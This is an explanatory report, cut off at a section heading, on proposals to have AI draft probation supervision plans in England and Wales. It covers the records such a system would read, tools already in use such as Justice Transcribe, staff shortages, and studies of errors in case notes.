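# AI-generated supervision plans in probation: data, officer oversight and accountability

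## Supervision plans and how probation officers make them

Probation is the supervision of people who serve a criminal sentence, or part of one, in the community. A person on probation meets a probation officer at set intervals and must follow conditions set by the court or the terms of release, such as doing unpaid work, attending drug treatment or staying away from a victim's street. The officer sets out how this will happen in a supervision plan, which officials in England and Wales call a sentence plan and many American agencies call a case plan. Governments, researchers and software companies have proposed artificial intelligence (AI) systems that would draft the plan from a person's file for the officer to accept, change or reject.

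In England and Wales, the Probation Service does this work. It is part of HM Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS), an agency of the Ministry of Justice. It had 258,332 people under supervision on 31 March 2026, according to the ministry's *Offender management statistics quarterly*. *Building an effective and resilient Probation Service* (2025), a review by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, gives a total of 241,540 a year earlier, though the two counts are not directly comparable. The earlier total included 166,853 people in the community, and officers were preparing the rest for release from prison.

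Some of the people supervised in the community are serving a community order, a sentence for offences that do not call for prison. Others have a suspended sentence order, under which the court has suspended a prison term on condition that they comply with the order and commit no further offences. The rest have left prison, most of them "on licence", serving the remainder of the sentence under conditions. Officers rated 12% of the people in the community as a high or very high risk of serious harm in June 2021 and 22% in December 2024. Serious harm is defined as a life-threatening or traumatic event from which recovery is likely to be difficult or impossible.

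### What a plan contains

Everyone under supervision must have a plan, under HMPPS's *Sentence Management in the Community Policy Framework* (2023). Its main parts are these:

| Part of the plan | What it settles | Rule or example in England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | How often the officer sees the person, and by what means | Face to face at least monthly for people on licence or with a rehabilitation requirement; weekly at high risk of serious harm |
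| Goals | What the person will work towards | Objectives must be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-limited |
| Activities | Treatment, programmes and unpaid work, and their order | Someone with a chronic drug problem may need help with that before work on offending |
| Restrictions | Where the person may live or go, and what they may do | Curfew, exclusion zone, electronic tag |
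| Risk management | Who is in danger, what would raise the danger, who would act | Compulsory from medium risk of serious harm upwards |
| Review | When the officer reconsiders the plan | After any significant change, or once the assessment is more than 12 months old |

The court order or licence fixes much of a supervision plan. A court can attach up to 14 kinds of requirement to a community or suspended sentence order, and a person on licence must keep to the licence conditions. The officer can propose changes to either but cannot rewrite them. The officer decides the order of the work, who delivers it, how much contact to have above the minimum and what to do if things go wrong. A plan therefore mixes legal terms, which have to be copied exactly, with professional choices on which two competent officers might differ.

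The rules also change, so a plan that follows the 2023 minimums exactly could be out of date. Since April 2024, a scheme called Reset has generally suspended contact in the last third of the licence period. Since April 2025, another scheme, called Impact, has suspended supervision after 16 weeks for people at lower risk.

### From the first meeting to the review

A senior probation officer allocates the case to a named officer. That officer should first meet the person on probation face to face within one working day of release from prison, or within five working days of a community or suspended sentence. Around this time the officer asks other agencies for information, such as any concerns about a child's safety. In the first meetings the officer also explains the rules of the sentence and what happens if the person breaks them.

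The officer then assesses the person by interviewing them, reading the case record and working through the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a structured set of questions about offending, circumstances and danger to others. HMPPS asks officers to involve the person actively, an approach it describes as "do with" rather than "do to", so that the person identifies problems and strengths for themselves and says what they want to achieve. The goals should likewise combine the person's own aims with whatever is necessary to reduce the risk.

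The plan is due within 15 working days of the first appointment. Officers met that deadline for 87% of people in 2024-25, against a target of 95%, according to the National Audit Office. The named officer is responsible for the finished plan, and a manager oversees it "where relevant", not as a fixed step in every case. Officers in Wales were already adopting work prepared by others when HMPPS wrote its 2023 rules. A central hub there helps to build plans by identifying suitable services and putting them in order, while the officer keeps overall responsibility.

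During supervision, the officer must record each contact within one working day and give reasons for any professional judgement. New allegations, a move to another officer, a breach, a recall or a completed programme should prompt a review of the plan. The review can loosen the plan as well as tighten it, and an officer may apply to end an order early if the person has made good progress.

### How much supervision, and for what

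These steps are based on the risk-need-responsivity model, a set of principles for matching supervision to the person. The risk principle says that the probation service should give more supervision to people who are more likely to reoffend. Under the need principle, officers should prioritise problems that contribute to offending, which the literature calls criminogenic needs. Under the responsivity principle, they should fit the work to the person's abilities, personality and way of learning. For example, someone who struggles to read may need the same programme as other people but with a different workbook.

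The Probation Service turns the first two principles into categories by assigning each case a tier from A to D for risk and a separate level from 0 to 3 for the number and complexity of needs. OASys scores eight needs: accommodation; education, training and employment; relationships; lifestyle; drug misuse; alcohol misuse; thinking and behaviour; and attitudes. Responsivity is harder to categorise because it depends on things an officer tends to learn by talking to the person on probation.

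HMPPS reports that following the three principles is associated with less reoffending. Critics object that the model treats people as collections of faults to remove and neglects their strengths. HMPPS disagrees, arguing that good work on the needs it targets builds new abilities and draws out strengths. That argument concerns how officers should apply the model, but a plan listing only risks and deficits would still satisfy the first two principles as written.

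### Scores, judgement and language models

Three quite different things can contribute to a plan, and people often run them together under the name of "algorithms" or "AI".

A risk score is a number that a statistical formula calculates from recorded facts. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale uses age, gender, current offence and criminal history to calculate a percentage likelihood of reconviction. The Risk of Serious Recidivism tool estimates the chance of a seriously harmful offence that leads to conviction within two years. A reconviction score of 40% means that, if the formula is well calibrated, about 40 in every 100 people with similar recorded facts will be reconvicted. The score doesn't show which 40 they will be, or what to do about any of them.

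In structured professional judgement, the officer considers a fixed set of questions and then makes the decision. The Spousal Assault Risk Assessment, for example, covers 20 factors in cases of violence against a partner. It produces no total score, and the officer weighs the answers and gives reasons. HMPPS says that structured tools predict proven reoffending better than unstructured judgement, which is open to bias, but it tells officers to consider the scores alongside everything else they know.

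OASys displays statistical scores and leads the officer through the questions, the judgement about serious harm and the plan. The officer writes the reasoning and the plan, so OASys is not a generative system. HMPPS is replacing it with a digital service called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS).

Developers train a large language model (LLM) on very large amounts of text, and it writes by repeatedly producing a likely next fragment. It can summarise a set of case notes or use them to write a paragraph of a plan in passable official prose. But if an LLM writes that someone "presents a medium risk of serious harm", that phrase need not come from a risk formula. It may repeat an officer's earlier rating or a score in the file, or it may just be what such documents usually say at that point, and a reader cannot tell which from the sentence alone.

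### What follows from a bad plan

The most serious failure is to miss a danger to someone else. When HMPPS audited its own work in 2023-24, it rated 38% of the risk management plans it reviewed as failing in significant areas. One reason was that officers had left out risks specific to the case, such as the safety of a child, that should have prompted action if they got worse. Outside inspectors judged in 2024 that officers had adequately assessed the risk of harm in 28% of cases, compared with 60% in 2018-19. The National Audit Office, which reports both results, cautions that the inspectors had changed their methods in between. Officers completed 87% of plans on time, so they can evidently meet the deadline without understanding the danger well.

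HM Inspectorate of Probation's *National findings* (2026), published in September, reported that officers still too often missed patterns of harmful behaviour and chances to protect victims and children. The inspectors blamed staff shortages, turnover, inexperience and constant policy changes, not front-line staff, who were "generally trying their best". These conditions had led to too much reliance on following procedure and too little on judgement and analysis. Software that produces complete, well-worded plans more quickly would deal with the procedural part of that problem but might do nothing for the rest.

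A plan can also demand too much. Intensive work with people who have few needs and pose little risk wastes scarce time, and HMPPS warns that in some circumstances it could make them more likely to reoffend. Appointments could clash with a job, for example. Nacro's *The Better Futures Project* (2026), a briefing based on interviews with 74 people the charity had supported, concludes that rehabilitation can suffer when managing risk takes precedence over it or becomes the only aim. Because the interviewees were all Nacro clients, their accounts of supervision are better evidence of what it is like to live under an overbearing plan than of how common such plans are.

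Each appointment or restriction in a plan is also one that the person may fail to keep. Someone on a community order gets warnings and two chances to re-engage before the case returns to court, where the penalties include a new custodial sentence. A person on licence gets three chances, after which the officer may start a recall to prison if the failures continue. The Ministry of Justice reports 13,193 recalls between January and March 2026, 31% more than in the same quarter of 2025. That total doesn't show how many recalls began with an unrealistic plan, since it also includes people whose behaviour had become dangerous and who would have been recalled sooner under a good plan.

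### The workload behind the interest in automation

Officers told HMPPS that an initial risk assessment and sentence plan took them 7.2 hours on average, but HMPPS thought six hours should be enough. According to the National Audit Office, this was part of a wider review of how long probation tasks take. HMPPS had set its target for sentence management, the work of supervising people throughout a sentence, at 10,298 full-time equivalent staff. On its revised timings, it needed 15,658. The difference of around 5,400 posts is 34% of the number required. On the timings staff reported, it needed 17,170, and the underestimate rose to 40%. About 8,300 people were in post in April 2024, roughly half the number needed.

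Workloads and vacancy rates vary by region. HMPPS measures workload as a percentage of an officer's capacity, and between January 2022 and April 2024 the average for qualified probation officers was 118%. The average was 104% in Wales and reached 126% in four regions, including London and the East of England. In July 2025 it still exceeded 100% in ten of the twelve regions. These percentages understate workloads because HMPPS calculated them with the old timings. London had the highest vacancy rate for probation officers in March 2025, at 35%, compared with 21% nationally.

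HMPPS has tried to address its staff shortage by recruiting more people and reducing the amount of supervision. After allowing for both, it estimated in July 2025 that it would still be 3,150 staff short in 2026-27, out of about 15,000 needed for sentence management. Using the times that staff reported would add about 1,500 to the gap. The Public Accounts Committee examined the problem in *Efficiency and resilience of the Probation Service* (2026). In its press release, republished by WiredGov, the committee doubted that HMPPS really understood how many staff it needed.

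The Probation Service's total staff grew by 1,310 full-time equivalents in the year to June 2026, according to HMPPS's *HM Prison and Probation Service workforce quarterly* (2026), but it remained short of qualified probation officers. It had 5,445, which was 1,935 below its target of 7,380. In March 2025 the shortfall had been 1,479. It grew partly because the target rose, but the number of officers in post also fell. Only qualified officers may manage high-risk cases. Another 2,099 full-time equivalent staff were training for the qualification, which can take 27 months. In August 2026 more than 90% backed walkouts over workloads in an indicative ballot of Napo, the probation union, according to Civil Service World's *Probation officers vote in favour of strike action* (2026).

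Saving an hour on each plan helps the service a great deal. In 2025, HMPPS expected digital and process changes of every kind, including AI tools, to free the equivalent of about 1,700 staff, fewer than it had originally hoped.

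## What has been proposed and what is already in use

By autumn 2026, probation staff across England and Wales were using AI to write up their meetings and search their case notes. AI-generated supervision plans were still only a proposal there. An independent review and a government policy paper each briefly raised the idea in 2025, but the tools that followed dealt with other parts of the job.

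### The 2025 proposals

In May 2025, the Independent Sentencing Review, which the former justice secretary David Gauke led for the government, suggested that government and industry develop an AI assistant for probation. The assistant would give low-risk people basic support, generate "personalised rehabilitation plans" and analyse compliance data to predict breaches. It could also put people in touch with local housing, employment, education and mental health services. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uses and risks for HM Inspectorate of Probation, quotes the review's proposal.

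These tasks carry very different risks. Pointing someone to a housing service is similar to running a directory, whereas a plan imposes obligations. An assistant that did all of these tasks would also predict whether people would fail to meet demands it had suggested. The quoted passage limits basic support to low-risk people, but it is unclear whether the same limit applies to writing plans.

The Review drew on SherlockAI, which was then on trial with people leaving prison, and on a chatbot that US academics had developed for supervising people on parole. Its other suggestions for probation included AI note-taking and software that would analyse behaviour and compliance history to judge whether someone was suitable for a community sentence. It also suggested combining that analysis with facial recognition to track a person's movements in public. Note-taking was the least contentious of these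 ideas and the quickest to reach officers.

The Ministry of Justice published its *AI action plan for justice* on 31 July 2025. The plan set priorities for three years, subject to funding, and promised that AI would support human judgement, not replace it. For probation, the early priorities were transcription and search. In the "longer term", according to the plan's section on data, a single, secure identity for each person in the criminal justice system would allow AI to calculate changing risk scores, create personalised rehabilitation plans and recommend support based on someone's health, education or employment history.

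The ministry made AI planning depend on joining up records it called fragmented and inconsistent in the same passage. It also did not specify a method. The document uses "AI" for everything from statistical learning to language models. A "personalised plan" could mean several pages of generated prose or just a list of courses matched to a person's recorded needs, and these would need quite different checks.

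### Progress after a year

The ministry published its one-year progress report on 24 September 2026, according to the UK government's online roadmap for its digital services. The roadmap also shows that development of the single identity, now called Justice ID, began in June 2026. Officials started fingerprint trials in a few prisons in August, and by September they had finished user research and prototype testing on how the service might help staff who manage people in the community. The groundwork for AI-written plans was therefore at the pilot stage.

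The Ministry of Justice's companion website, the *AI Action Plan Explorer*, presents case studies from the first year, none of which involves drafting a supervision plan. The site shows only a selection, so it could have left out a small trial, but it is unlikely to have left out a planning tool in national use. The ministry's priority for the second year is to "scale what works", which favours the tools it already has.

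According to one entry on the site, all Ministry of Justice staff, including those in its agencies, now have Copilot Chat, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, for drafting, summarising and research. An officer could ask it for a paragraph of a plan, even though nobody has built an official tool for drafting plans. The ministry doesn't report whether officers do this, so some plans may contain AI-written text.

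Another tool, Laurium, extracts structured information from large numbers of free-text case notes. Analysts have used it to study subjects such as parental imprisonment and treatment requirements in community sentences. A planning system would need the same kind of material, but Laurium is used to inform policy, not to advise an officer about one person.

### The new sentence plan

ARNS, the replacement for OASys, is the system most easily mistaken for an AI planner. In October 2025 an MP referred to the AI action plan and asked when ARNS would come into use. The minister Jake Richards replied that a small group of practitioners in four regions was testing it and that parts of it would start to roll out nationally from March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Administration of Justice*, 2025). The sentence plan launched nationally in April. The government's roadmap lists it under a heading about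 "digital probation services and AI tools", alongside Justice Transcribe, online check-ins and Manage People on Probation, but does not specify which of the four use AI.

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues write that ARNS "produces" risk assessments, risk management plans and sentence plans, but the features they describe are more modest than composing these documents. ARNS draws on statistical reoffending data and automates tasks such as sending appointment reminders by text message. They treat AI as something that ARNS might support later, and describe the current use of AI in probation as limited and administrative. Neither the minister's answer nor the roadmap mentions AI drafting in the sentence plan. On this evidence, the ARNS plan launched in April 2026 is a digital planning service that does not use AI to write plans. Richards also said that further capabilities would follow over time,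 so AI drafting could be added under the same name.

Statistical scores are also gaining influence over supervision plans. *Managing Workload in England and Wales*, by Barrow and Matthews, two senior probation managers in Wales, describes a supervision model with seven tiers, A to G, as part of the changes for 2026. The model gives statistical tools more weight in deciding a person's tier, and each tier has a minimum and a maximum level of supervision. A formula can therefore help determine how often an officer sees someone before an officer or an AI system writes the plan. The model also requires officers to review assessments and plans more often, which means more writing. Because the service aims to cut its workloads by 25% by April 2027, this strengthens the case for automating some of that writing.

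### Early release and the reports of October 2026

Since 1 October 2026, a new scheme under the Sentencing Act 2026 has let eligible prisoners leave after serving a third of their sentence, instead of 40% or 50%. Around 700 people left prison on the first day, according to British media reports cited in Xinhua's *Early release of prisoners begins in England, Wales under new scheme* (2026), and about 4,500 are due to be released early by June 2027. Prisons were at 98% of usable capacity in the week the scheme began.

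The scheme moves work from prisons to probation. Under the new structure, people serve a period in custody, then a period of supervision in the community, then a final stage. The charity network Clinks (2026) published a letter about the changes that tells voluntary organisations to expect more emphasis on showing progress against each person's identified needs. Hewson (2026), in *PRT comment*, quotes Pia Sinha, chief executive of the Prison Reform Trust, warning that the new licence conditions could increase a recall population already at a record level and put more pressure on an overstretched probation service.

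On 14 October, The National published *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026), with a standfirst reporting the opposition's claim that the releases left more criminals "laughing at victims". The new rule sets the release point for eligible prisoners as a fraction of their sentence, which leaves little room for AI to choose whom to release, although a reader could take the headline to mean that it was doing so.

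In the official record for 2026, AI has a smaller part in releases. In April the government introduced two safeguards against releasing people by mistake: AI-enabled software that extracts key information from emailed court warrants, so that they reach the right prison promptly, and data-linking technology for prisoners' digital profiles. Staff calculate release dates with a separate digital service, which officials updated for the new Act. In probation, the National Audit Office published a case study of Justice Transcribe, a note-taking tool, on 14 October.

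### Justice Transcribe

Justice Transcribe is the most visible AI tool used by probation staff in England and Wales. The tool, which the Ministry of Justice built in-house, records and transcribes supervision meetings and produces a structured summary for the case record. In October 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, announced that 1,000 officers would receive it, the Law Gazette reported. By September 2026 the ministry had extended it to more than 12,000 "probation officers". That is over twice the number of qualified probation officers in post, so the figure must include other probation staff.

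Between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026, the tool summarised more than 1.5 million meetings. This count comes from the software's usage logs and is good evidence that staff have adopted the tool. It doesn't measure how accurate the summaries are, and any transcription errors that an officer misses go into the record that later plans rely on.

The evidence on time saved is much weaker. *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), a series of short Ministry of Justice releases, estimates the hours saved by multiplying the number of meetings by ten minutes. The ministry calls this figure a "broad operational assumption", based on advice from an HMPPS team that the tool may save around ten minutes per meeting. The estimate was 25,000 hours from 150,000 meetings in February 2026, about 133,000 hours from 800,000 meetings in June, and 200,000 hours from 1.2 million meetings by the end of July. The totals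 would be the same if officers spent all ten minutes correcting the summaries. The ministry describes the results as illustrative and notes that they do not account for differences in meeting length or summary quality.

A second, more widely repeated figure is a saving of 450,000 hours a year. The ministry's June release presents it as a forecast for staff who supervise sentences, modelled from assumptions about adoption of the tool, time saved per meeting and the number of meetings. If the model uses the same ten minutes per meeting, it requires 2.7 million meetings a year. Staff added about 400,000 summaries between 2 June and 29 July, an annual rate of roughly 2.6 million, so the number of meetings looks realistic, but the time saved per meeting still needs to be measured.

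The National Audit Office's *Productivity improvement*, the October case study, uses Justice Transcribe as an example for civil servants considering similar projects. It covers how the ministry and HMPPS chose, tested, introduced and evaluated the tool. According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, a news report on the case study, the auditors put the potential saving at an estimated 450,000 hours a year. The figure matches the ministry's June forecast, so it shouldn't be treated as an independent measurement. Staff also reported spending less time on notes, keeping better records and engaging more effectively with the people they supervised.

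Other indicators are also favourable but have similar limits. During the pilot, the Ministry of Justice claimed a 75% cut in note-taking time. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite a later reported figure of 50%. By June 2026, users had given the tool an average of 4.7 stars out of 5 in more than 63,000 reviews, though the ministry warns that the reviews were voluntary and may not represent all users. It seems very likely that many officers find the tool useful, but it is much less certain how much time it saves once the time spent checking its output is counted.

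Even if the forecast is accurate, it is small compared with the staff shortage. Divided among 12,000 users, 450,000 hours is less than an hour a week each. If a full-time year is about 1,600 working hours, the total equals about 280 posts, around a sixth of the 1,700 HMPPS expected from its digital and process changes.

McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe a trial in which Hertfordshire police used language models to generate witness statements. This reduced work for the officers taking the statements but increased it for their colleagues and prosecutors, who had to disclose every version that the AI tool had helped to produce. A probation service that kept successive AI drafts of each plan could face a similar problem if a case were disputed.

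### Search, check-ins and other tools

Officers can also search the notes in nDelius by meaning. Ordinary search looks for the words typed. The newer function uses a language model from Mixedbread AI to find notes on a similar subject, even if they are worded differently or contain spelling mistakes. For example, a search for "threats to partner" might find a note that a man "said he would hurt her". The officer still reads the notes and decides what they mean for the plan.

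The ministry is piloting a tool in the courts that comes closer to drafting documents. Before sentencing, a probation officer may interview the defendant and write a pre-sentence report to advise the court. The software uses a recording of the interview to generate structured draft notes, which the officer reviews and refines. The officer remains the author of the report and uses the notes as one of several inputs. The pilot will examine efficiency, the quality and consistency of reports, and whether they contribute to better-informed sentencing. Its results would be useful to anyone designing a system that drafts supervision plans, since both tasks require an officer to correct machine-generated text about a person they have met.

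Two further tools deal directly with people on probation. One is online check-ins, launched nationally in April 2026, which let people report on their wellbeing and support needs between meetings. Officers use the answers to prepare for face-to-face meetings. People also submit a video of themselves, which software compares with a photograph on file, and a probation practitioner verifies the match. The ministry classes the system as non-generative AI because it compares images and doesn't write anything.

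Fred is a chatbot that explains appointments, unpaid work, licence conditions and rehabilitation activities. The ministry is piloting it in London, Norfolk and North Kent. Fred does not propose new requirements or make decisions about how officers manage a sentence. The ministry describes early feedback as very positive, but the only comment it quotes is from a person who said Fred would have been "a lifeline" when they left prison. That comment is encouraging about the idea, but it is little evidence of how well the chatbot answers questions.

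### Case planning in the United States

The American non-profit Recidiviz, which supplies software to corrections agencies, has built a planning tool. The tool collects a person's own account through a chatbot or from a recorded interview, turns it into an action plan and adds local services that might meet the person's needs. A member of staff then reviews the result.

This is the supplier's description of the process, and it can't show how often staff find mistakes or whether the plans help people stay out of trouble. Starting a plan from an interview can bring out goals and practical obstacles that are missing from the case record, but people may leave out facts that make them dangerous to someone else. A plan based mainly on an interview would need to be checked against the record before an officer could rely on it to manage risk.

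Earlier American research focused on prediction and monitoring. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, supported two projects that began in 2020. In Georgia, the Integrated Dynamic Risk Assessment for Community Supervision (IDRACS) was meant to update risk estimates as a person's circumstances changed, so that officers wouldn't have to depend on a score from the start of supervision. Purdue University's project in Indiana was meant to detect signs of risky behaviour using data from portable and wearable devices. Both were designed to alert officers to changes, but officers would still have had to decide how to respond and write that into a plan.

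The table gives the position in autumn 2026 for England and Wales, with Recidiviz for comparison.

| System | Task | Place | Status | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Sentencing Review's AI assistant | Generate rehabilitation plans, predict breaches | England and Wales | Proposed, May 2025 | None; a suggestion |
| AI action plan's personalised plans | Create plans from linked records | England and Wales | Proposed for the longer term, July 2025 | None; Justice ID still in pilot |
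| ARNS sentence plan | Digital sentence planning, with no AI drafting described | England and Wales | National launch, April 2026 | Government's report of strong uptake |
| Justice Transcribe | Transcribe and summarise meetings | England and Wales | Routine use | Usage counts, user ratings, modelled time savings |
| nDelius semantic search | Find relevant case notes | England and Wales | In use | Description of the function |
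| Online check-ins | Collect updates, match faces | England and Wales | National launch, April 2026 | Government's report of strong uptake |
| Pre-sentence report notes | Draft notes from recorded interviews | Courts in England and Wales | Pilot | Results to come |
| Fred | Explain requirements to people on probation | London, Norfolk, North Kent | Pilot | Early feedback reported by the ministry |
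| Recidiviz's case planning tool | Draft an action plan and suggest services | United States | Supplier's product | Supplier's description |

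## The records a planning system would read

Any system that drafts supervision plans has to work from records other people have written. In England and Wales, the case management system, nDelius, holds contact notes, pre-sentence reports and details of community and prison sentences, as McClory-Tiarks and colleagues describe. Officers complete assessments in OASys or its successor, ARNS. Police forces, clinics, landlords and councils keep their own files, and probation officers see only what those bodies send them.

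Most of the records a planning system would read were written for purposes other than planning supervision. A police officer writes up a call-out to decide whether to investigate, and a housing officer notes rent arrears because a tenancy is at stake. Each leaves out things a probation officer would want to know.

| Source | Who produces it, and why | How fresh it is | Use in a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
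| Convictions and sentence terms | Courts and police, to record the offence and what the sentence requires | Accurate until someone with authority changes the terms | Requirements, exclusion zones and end dates, copied exactly |
| Risk scores | A formula, to sort people by likelihood of reoffending | Correct for the facts on the day of calculation | Amount of supervision |
| Assessment answers | Probation or prison officers, to judge needs and danger | Can be a year old or more | Goals, treatment, risk measures |
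| Contact notes | The officer, often starting from a machine summary, to document a meeting | Due within one working day | Recent changes and obstacles |
| Attendance and breach history | Officers and the staff who run unpaid work or programmes, to enforce the sentence | Usually days | Appointments the person can realistically keep |
| Prison reports | Prison staff, to manage custody and prepare for release | Stops at release | Courses completed, conduct, people to avoid |
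| Police reports | Police officers, to investigate and protect | Hours to years; the outcome may be missing | Possible danger to a partner, child or neighbour |
| Health and drug treatment reports | Clinicians and treatment workers, to treat the person | Depends on when they last shared anything | Treatment already under way, appointment times |
| Housing information | Councils, landlords and hostels, to allocate and manage homes | Can go out of date overnight | Address, travel, whether a curfew is workable |
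| Children's services reports | Social workers, to protect a child | Can change with any new concern | Limits on contact with children |
| Electronic tags | A device and monitoring staff, to check curfews and zones | Minutes to days | Compliance, and whether a restriction is still needed |
| Online check-ins | The person on probation, to report on wellbeing and needs | Days | Subjects for the next meeting |
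| Meeting transcripts | Software, to save the officer from taking notes | Same day | What the person actually said and agreed to |
| The person's own account | The person on probation, to explain themselves or ask for help | Dates from the last time someone asked | Aims, strengths, practical limits |

The date on an entry can mislead because it usually shows when someone typed the entry, which may be years after the event. An assessment from last month may describe a drug habit that ended in 2019. A drafting system would need both dates, but in many notes the date of the event is missing or given only as a vague phrase such as "a while back".

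Several of these sources also depend on each other. According to Statewatch's *UK* (2025), a civil liberties organisation's investigation into the OASys scores, the general reoffending and violence predictors each start with the reconviction score and add the officer's answers on subjects such as accommodation, drug misuse and temper control. An officer who wrongly records a drug problem may therefore also raise the score, and will probably repeat the mistake in the written assessment. Anyone who treated the answer, the score and the written assessment as separate evidence would be counting one mistake three times.

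Statewatch calls OASys an AI system that uses machine learning, whereas McClory-Tiarks and colleagues class it as a statistical assessment framework that does not use AI. They mainly disagree about the label. Under either description, OASys applies a formula to the answers entered, so a wrong answer produces a wrong score.

The formulas also become outdated. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues cite 2024 Ministry of Justice research which found that the tools need to be revalidated as patterns of offending change. An official evaluation quoted by Statewatch had found that people reoffended significantly less than the scores predicted. An old score can therefore be wrong even if it was based on accurate facts. The Offender Group Reconviction Scale also recently became the All Reoffending Predictor, so a long file may contain scores under both names, and software would have to recognise them as successive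 versions of the same measure.

### Why free text matters

Software can easily read coded fields, but officers often put the important details in the free-text notes beside them. Elyazori, Thurman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Probation and Parole Records Using Natural Language Processing*, measured how often this happens in one American state. They studied the supervision conditions of more than 3,000 people whose cases opened between 2017 and 2021. The agency had 120 codes for conditions, twelve of which meant "other". Under one of those, officers had typed "Defendant not to drive", "Seek employment/school" and "Gun registry". In 48% of the records, nobody could tell what the condition was without reading the officer's note.

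The researchers sorted the conditions into 66 categories, had people with a background in criminology or policy label the records, and trained four kinds of software to do the same. Two were older statistical methods that weigh the words in a note. The others, BERT and T5, were early language models. The team trained the software on 70% of the records, tuned it on 10% and tested it on the remaining 20%. They kept each person's records within a single group so that the software couldn't score well by recognising someone from the training records.

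They reported accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the software's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true labels that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect score is 1. T5 did best overall, scoring at least 0.97 on community service, victim-related and driving conditions, which officers tend to write in the same few words. It scored 0.82 or less on some groups with many similar categories. If precision and recall were both 0.82, 18 of every 100 labels the software assigned would be wrong, and it would miss 18 of every 100 labels it should have assigned.

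Even at the better figure of 97%, software can miss conditions when it reads a whole file. People in the study's setting typically have between 8 and 30 conditions. Suppose someone has 15, and seven of them, which might include an order to stay away from a victim, depend on a note. If the software recognises each of those seven 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.97⁷, or about 19%.

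Karine Megerdoomian, Charles Horowitz and Amy Marsh describe a larger American project that tried to build a history from the notes, in Federal Probation's *Special Issue on Technology and Criminal Justice* (2023). Its software searched the federal records of 98,389 people for substance use, mental disorders and treatment. It processed more than 62 million sentences from pre-sentence investigations, psychological assessments, treatment reports and over 14 million entries in officers' running notes.

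The software first extracted the text from scanned and electronic documents, then analysed the grammar of each sentence to establish who had done what, and when. This let it ignore a mention of schizophrenia in a defendant's mother, and treat "denied smoking marijuana" as the defendant's denial. It grouped different words for the same condition, counting both "chronic depression" and "depressive tendencies" as depressive disorder. It worked out dates from phrases such as "diagnosed at age 20". A separate statistical model classified how each treatment had ended, with 85% accuracy. The results went into a database that linked each person to their diagnoses, treatments and dates.

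Adding the officers' notes to the formal reports changed the results considerably:

| Finding | Formal reports only | With officers' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Any history of substance use | 79% | 93% |
| Substance use during supervision | 16% | 28% |
| Any treatment for substance use | 44% | 58% |
| Treatment, or intended treatment, during supervision | 21% | 35% |

These increases of 12 to 14 percentage points suggest that formal reports leave out a great deal. But the team had checked the software's accuracy on about 500 sentences from pre-sentence and treatment reports, and it performed worse on officers' notes, which are full of shorthand, misspellings and unfinished sentences. Some of the increase may therefore be due to software errors.

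The 93% includes informal reports of use, and people mentioned alcohol most often. Only about 15% had an official diagnosis of a substance use disorder. If a planning system read "history of substance use" as a need for treatment, it would send nearly everyone to a drug service.

The software also counted one course of treatment as two if one sentence recorded its start and the next its end, and it didn't reliably separate past conditions from current ones. Some of these errors are tolerable when a researcher is counting diagnoses across 98,000 people, but not when an officer is deciding whether a man needs treatment this month.

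Language models have improved a lot since 2023, and a current one would very likely handle shorthand and events spread over several sentences better. It still couldn't recover a date that the officer never wrote down. In Britain, the newer work includes Laurium, the Ministry of Justice tool that extracts information from case notes for policy research. Analysts have used it since September 2025 to study subjects including children on remand and drug recovery wings in prisons. The ministry's descriptions of this work give no accuracy figures, so they don't show how well Laurium would read one person's file.

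### How false entries get in and stay

OASys produces a lot of material for a planning system to read. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, and the database then held more than seven million risk scores, according to figures that Statewatch obtained from the Ministry of Justice. An official guide from 2005 warned that assessments based on poor information would themselves be poor.

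Statewatch also spoke to several people in prison who said their assessments contained false information. Some had the wrong offence or number of offences on file, including offences much more serious than their own. A co-defendant's details also appeared as if they belonged to the person assessed. Several Black and minority ethnic prisoners said assessors had labelled them as involved in gangs without evidence. One man said staff had added the label because of the people he associated with in prison.

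The prisoners' own accounts show several ways a record can go wrong, but they come from a small group who had reason to complain, so they can't show how common such entries are. The errors would be hard to spot from the file alone, because "has gang links" reads the same whether it is based on a conviction, a police officer's suspicion or a guess about someone's friends. Before an allegation can be used in a plan, the record needs to show who made it, when, and what happened next. What happened next is the most likely to be missing, since an investigation that ends without charge may give nobody a reason to write to probation.

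Reviews can make old mistakes worse. An officer with too many cases has good reason to start from the previous assessment and change only what is new, so each review puts a more recent date on unchecked entries. In University of Birmingham research quoted by Statewatch, a man serving a life sentence compared the process to "a small snowball running downhill" that picks up inaccurate entries as it goes. He said he had become "a construct of their imagination". Bradley Read writes about a related problem, the effect of parole dossiers on people's identity and rehabilitation, in the Probation Institute's *Probation Quarterly* (2026).

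Repetition is a particular problem for software that looks for patterns. Five assessments that mention a weapon may look like strong evidence, even if four officers copied a single report from 2016. A system could reduce this risk by tracing each statement to its earliest appearance and counting it once, which is feasible if the old versions survive with their dates and authors.

Challenging a record doesn't always correct it. One prisoner told Statewatch that after he challenged a higher risk score, staff accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct that resembles the original offending. If his account is right, his challenge led to another damaging entry in his record. People on probation have legal rights to see and correct their data, but a planning system would also need to receive the correction and stop using older copies.

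Progress is harder to find in a probation file than failure. A missed appointment produces an entry, a decision about whether the excuse is acceptable and perhaps a warning letter. Someone who keeps every appointment, stays sober and looks after their children may produce a year of notes that read "attended, no concerns". McClory-Tiarks and colleagues warn that inflexible AI systems may fail to reflect progress. The federal study also had incomplete records of progress. In its data, published by Federal Probation, a treatment counted as "successful" if nobody had discontinued, terminated or extended it. That was a reasonable choice given the records, but it is weak evidence that the treatment helped.

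Software can't identify progress that is missing from the records. Someone has to record it, for example by asking at each review what has improved and which restrictions are no longer necessary.

### Errors from transcription software

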